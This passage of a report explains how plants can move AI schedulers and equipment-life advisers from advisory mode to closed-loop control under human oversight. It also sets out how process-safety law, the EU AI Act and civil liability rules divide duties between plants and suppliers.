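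| Approved action | Changes the valve after the operator approves | The controller blocks every out-of-range command in tests | Any command gets past the block |
| Narrow closed loop | Moves the valve within 5% of the operator's setting | The holder keeps its reserve through 29 furnace stops | The reserve is breached or the level gauges disagree |
| Wider closed loop | Moves the valve within its normal range | Regular tests of the alarms, flare and manual control | Any of these tests fails |

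The plant should count difficult events such as furnace stops, because counting schedules exaggerates the evidence. A tool that produces a schedule every five minutes produces about 3,000 in ten days, but most of them repeat nearly the same situation. At two furnace stops a week, it takes about 15 weeks to observe 29. Even if the tool handled all 29 correctly, the plant could conclude only that its failure rate per stop is probably below one in ten, so the flare and the safety instrumented system must remain independent of the AI.

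Automating a second loop can upset the first. If the AI controls both the mixing valve and the boiler, both may respond to the same rise in the gasholder level and draw it down too far. Engineers should treat the pair as a new system and start again with shadow running. Any operator should be able to switch the AI off at once, and it should stay off until someone has reviewed the cause.

A bearing-life adviser could automate cautious actions first. It might order a spare, and later reduce the compressor's maximum load when the lower bound on the bearing's remaining life becomes short, provided the second compressor can carry the extra load. A person should still decide whether to postpone an inspection.

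Abbas and colleagues propose software that predicts when an operator is likely to fail and offers to take over part of the recovery. An overloaded operator may be unable to judge that offer. In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, AI advice helped least during the alarm flood. If a plant wants this function, engineers should decide in calm conditions which actions the software may take and test them in simulated alarm floods. Operators should also run each automated loop by hand at regular intervals. If they can no longer do so safely, the plant should return the loop to advisory mode.

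## What does the law require of plants and suppliers?

The law determines who is responsible for a leak, even though the plant can decide who may overrule a forecast. Most of that responsibility comes from process-safety laws that are older than the software and apply to the operator no matter how it set an inspection date. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some systems, and the main ones fall on suppliers.

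The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, Japan's plant guidelines and most technical standards are not law, but an inspector or a court may treat them as evidence of good practice.

### Inspection laws that apply with or without AI

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the binding Process Safety Management standard. The standard covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It exempts hydrocarbon fuels that a workplace only burns, so a steelworks has to check each of its gases separately.

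The standard's rules on equipment integrity cover pressure vessels, piping, relief devices, shutdown systems, controls and pumps. They do not name compressors but cover the interlocks and piping around them. The employer must inspect as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice require, and more often if experience shows the need. The rules have no matching provision that allows longer intervals because of favorable experience or a favorable forecast.

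Suppose a refinery relies on an AI forecast to measure a Class 1 pipe after eight years instead of five. API's codes are voluntary, but OSHA can enforce them as the good practice the refinery has chosen to follow. The refinery would therefore need the documented risk-based assessment that API 570 requires for intervals longer than its default limit. If the five-year interval is in the refinery's written procedures, changing it also requires a management-of-change review. The review must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who may authorise it. The forecast can be part of the technical basis, but it can't replace the inspection, because the refinery must record who inspected which equipment and what they found.

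The EU's Seveso III Directive binds operators through each member state's law. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above certain thresholds, with stricter duties for larger quantities. For flammable gases, the stricter duties begin at 50 tonnes. The gasholder in the earlier example would hold nearly 120 tonnes of converter gas at its limit of 90,000 cubic metres, assuming a density of about 1.3 kilograms per cubic metre.

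The Seveso Directive requires operators to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident and to be able to prove at any time that they have done so, but it sets no inspection interval. The operator's safety management system must control the risks of ageing and corrosion, with an inventory of equipment and a strategy for monitoring its condition. An operator that relies on a forecast to wait eight years before an inspection must therefore be ready to defend the forecast to the authorities, including for any component without measurements.

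The operator must also update its safety documents and inform the authority before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. It is less clear whether a longer inspection interval counts as such a modification, but the plant's own change-control procedure should cover it. National law may also set a fixed maximum interval. Germany, for example, generally requires an internal inspection of higher-risk pressure vessels every five years.

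Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act restricts ordinary plants the most. It generally applies to compressed gas at 1 megapascal (about ten times atmospheric pressure) or more, so it could cover the refinery compressor but not a gasholder near atmospheric pressure. The prefecture or an approved body must carry out a safety inspection of larger producers, generally once a year. These producers must also carry out their own periodic inspections and get permission for most changes to their production equipment.

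A plant must meet all of these requirements even if its forecasts are good. Since December 2023, however, the amended Act has allowed the government to certify operators whose safety management, including their use of technology, is advanced. Certified operators have more freedom over how and when they inspect. The government therefore assesses the whole organisation before relaxing the rules, which is a stricter test than checking the accuracy of one model.

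### When is the software high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Industrial software can become high-risk by two routes, and both depend on whether it is a "safety component":

- **Products:** the AI is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment.
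- **Infrastructure:** the AI is a safety component used in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

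A supplier therefore can't avoid the Act merely by describing a bearing-life model as a tool for reducing downtime. But the amended text does not settle whether to judge the danger of a failure with or without the plant's other protection. If the vibration trip works, an overestimate of bearing life may do no more than stop the compressor, but the same error could release gas if the trip is out of service.

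The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. The draft predates the July amendment, so a supplier should check for a final version before relying on it. Even a final version will only be guidance, and the draft acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

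The drafts treat similar software differently under the two routes. For products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the detection of worn parts as a safety function if a part's failure could hurt someone. The compressor adviser closely fits this description. For infrastructure, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats predictive maintenance for gas pipelines as not high-risk, because the tool does not directly control safety functions and separate safety systems keep working.

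The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is in scope if it supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The European Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability. That reasoning may be hard to defend now that the law expressly includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

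### The compressor adviser

Under the product route, whether software is covered depends partly on who supplies it and how. The European Commission would include an add-on or a remote service if it is meant to be part of a regulated product. A monitoring package from the compressor's manufacturer could qualify. A program that a refinery buys separately to read data from fifty machines is much harder to describe as part of any one of them.

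It is also uncertain whether a third-party assessment is needed. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists the categories of machinery that need special assessment procedures. The list does not include ordinary gas compressors, but it does include machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour. A model that keeps learning in service clearly fits that description, but it is debatable whether a model that stays fixed after training does.

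The two laws also define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a component qualifies only if its maker designs or intends it to fulfil a safety function and its failure endangers people. Under the AI Act, either condition is enough. An AI adviser sold only to save money could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act, but not under the Machinery Regulation, if its failure endangers people. The European Commission would apply the AI Act's definition when classifying a system as high-risk.

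The infrastructure route probably doesn't apply at a refinery, because the Act's list covers gas but not oil. If a gas network operator used the same adviser on a pipeline compressor, the Commission's pipeline example would suggest that the adviser is not high-risk. But that example assumes that other safety systems remain in place, so an operator that cancelled inspections because of the forecasts would have a weaker case for the exclusion.

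According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines also require that a member state has designated the AI's user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive before the AI counts as high-risk by this route. The Act's description of the category does not mention this condition, although its heading uses the term "critical infrastructure". The operator does not have to tell the supplier that it has been designated, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in the purchase documents. A supplier may therefore be unable to tell from its product alone whether these duties apply.

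### The steelworks scheduler

The gas scheduler is meant to save fuel, which is not a safety function, but its failure might still endanger people. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is a safety component despite its purpose if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A steelworks tool that sets a fuel mix raises the same concern on a larger scale. However, the EU's law on gas appliances excludes those designed for industrial processes, so the example alone does not bring the steelworks tool under the Act.

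In advisory mode, the scheduler is probably not high-risk. It serves the site as a whole rather than one regulated product, and an independent level switch and flare protect the gasholder. Steelmaking alone is also not a supply of gas, heating or electricity. This could change if the steelworks sells power to the grid or heat to a town, particularly if a member state has designated the business as a critical entity.

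The scheduler's legal status would be less certain if it controlled equipment directly instead of advising operators. Under the Machinery Regulation, several machines can count as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. Software that directly controls a gas-mixing station might be part of such an assembly, and its failure could more easily create a hazard.

| System | Product route | Infrastructure route |
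|---|---|---|
| Compressor adviser at a refinery | Uncertain | Probably not high-risk |
| The same adviser in a gas network | Uncertain | Probably not high-risk while other protection remains |
| Steelworks scheduler, advisory mode | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, unless the site supplies power or heat |
| Steelworks scheduler, closed loop | Uncertain | Uncertain if the site supplies power or heat |

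A system listed under the infrastructure route can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains. McCann FitzGerald expect this exception to help few infrastructure operators, because it was meant for systems that do minor supporting work, and a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

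### Duties for a high-risk system

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the plant the "deployer". The main duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. They are binding and divide the work like this:

| Subject | Supplier | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, reduce and test for foreseeable risks, including misuse, throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the supplier if it may be dangerous |
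| Records | Keep technical documents and make the software log events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Supply relevant and representative input data where it controls the data |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do so |

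A system could meet these duties and still give dangerous advice, because the Act sets no maximum error for a life forecast. The Act also does not require separate figures for overestimates and underestimates, so the plant's contract should ask the supplier to report the rate of dangerous errors.

The six-month minimum for logs is also too short for maintenance. If a model predicts that a bearing has two years left, the plant could lawfully delete the forecast long before anyone can check it. The plant should keep each forecast at least until a crew has replaced and examined the part.

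The Act requires the supplier to design the system so that human reviewers can remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewers catch. For infrastructure systems, the supplier normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

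A plant also becomes the provider if it develops a high-risk system for its own use, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a gas operator might start using a supplier's tool for ordering spare parts in place of safety inspections. If that makes the system high-risk, the operator takes on the supplier's duties. Under the July amendment, the original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A plant should check for such a clause before using a forecast for a new purpose.

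### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure systems and a year later for regulated products. The European Union postponed both dates because standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

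| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for infrastructure systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; deadline for the AI requirements in machinery law |
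| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The July amendment removed AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's existing health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay directly under the AI Act's high-risk duties.

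The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, records, accuracy, oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These do not include the article on deployers' duties. A plant that uses a high-risk machine may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties than one that uses high-risk pressure equipment, although its process-safety duties are the same.

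If a supplier lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining an AI model on new data is a significant change. Models that forecast equipment life need retraining when the plant or its equipment changes. A supplier might delay a useful update to keep the exemption, so the plant should ask how the supplier plans to handle retraining.

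### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

Safety regulators can penalise a plant or stop it from operating, but an injured person usually has to use civil law to get compensation. In April 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a guide to how existing civil law might apply to AI. The guide creates no new rules, and the courts may disagree with it. In *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”*, Shirane and Yasuda (2026) explain that the guide deals mainly with harm to third parties, such as a neighbour hurt by a gas leak. How the plant and the supplier divide the cost may depend on their contract.

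METI separates AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that replaces it. When AI only assists, the user owes the same care as without it. An engineer who leaves a noisy bearing in service can't defend the decision merely by pointing to the AI's forecast. The supplier's liability to third parties is usually limited, because the supplier can expect the user to check the output. But the supplier must explain the AI's limits and important risks, and may have to design safeguards where users can't easily foresee or control those risks.

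If the AI replaces judgement, the user no longer has to check every output. Instead, the user must build a sound process around the AI and run it properly, for example by deciding where people must step in and monitoring for a loss of accuracy. The supplier has to meet a higher standard because its customers organise their work around the output.

For the second category, METI requires both a real need to hand the decision to software, such as more work than people can manage, and the level of accuracy and safety that society expects. Where people used to do the work, an important test is whether the AI does it at least as well.

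METI gives the example of an inspection company that uses AI to screen X-ray images of bags and sends doubtful images to human reviewers. The AI rarely misses a blade, but one that it missed injures a customer. If the company had set up suitable human review, used skilled reviewers and checked the model for deterioration, it would probably not be liable merely because its reviewers had not checked every image.

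The compressor adviser would probably count as assistance, because a plant with a few critical compressors has time to review every forecast and so has little need to hand over the decision. If the software displays only warnings, the plant may in practice treat a bearing as healthy when no warning appears, but a court following the guide could still expect an engineer to have checked it.

METI's examples of assistance include software that plans delivery routes, which resembles an energy scheduler in advisory mode. A closed-loop scheduler that must act within seconds is easier to classify as a replacement for an operator, but the plant would still have to show that it performs at least as well as one. For thousands of small pumps, a plant may find it easy to show that it needs AI but difficult to show that the AI is accurate, because so few pumps run to failure.

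The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which binds companies through national law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still show that a defect caused the damage, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect. The directive does not cover damage to a compressor that a plant uses only for business, so the plant has to rely on its contract or other national law for that loss.

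The contract should therefore state which machines and loads the forecast covers, how often it may overestimate equipment life, and who monitors and retrains the model. It should also give the plant access to past forecasts and test results, which both sides will need if they disagree about the cause of a failure. The plant would keep its legal duty to inspect the equipment even if the supplier promised to pay for an accident.
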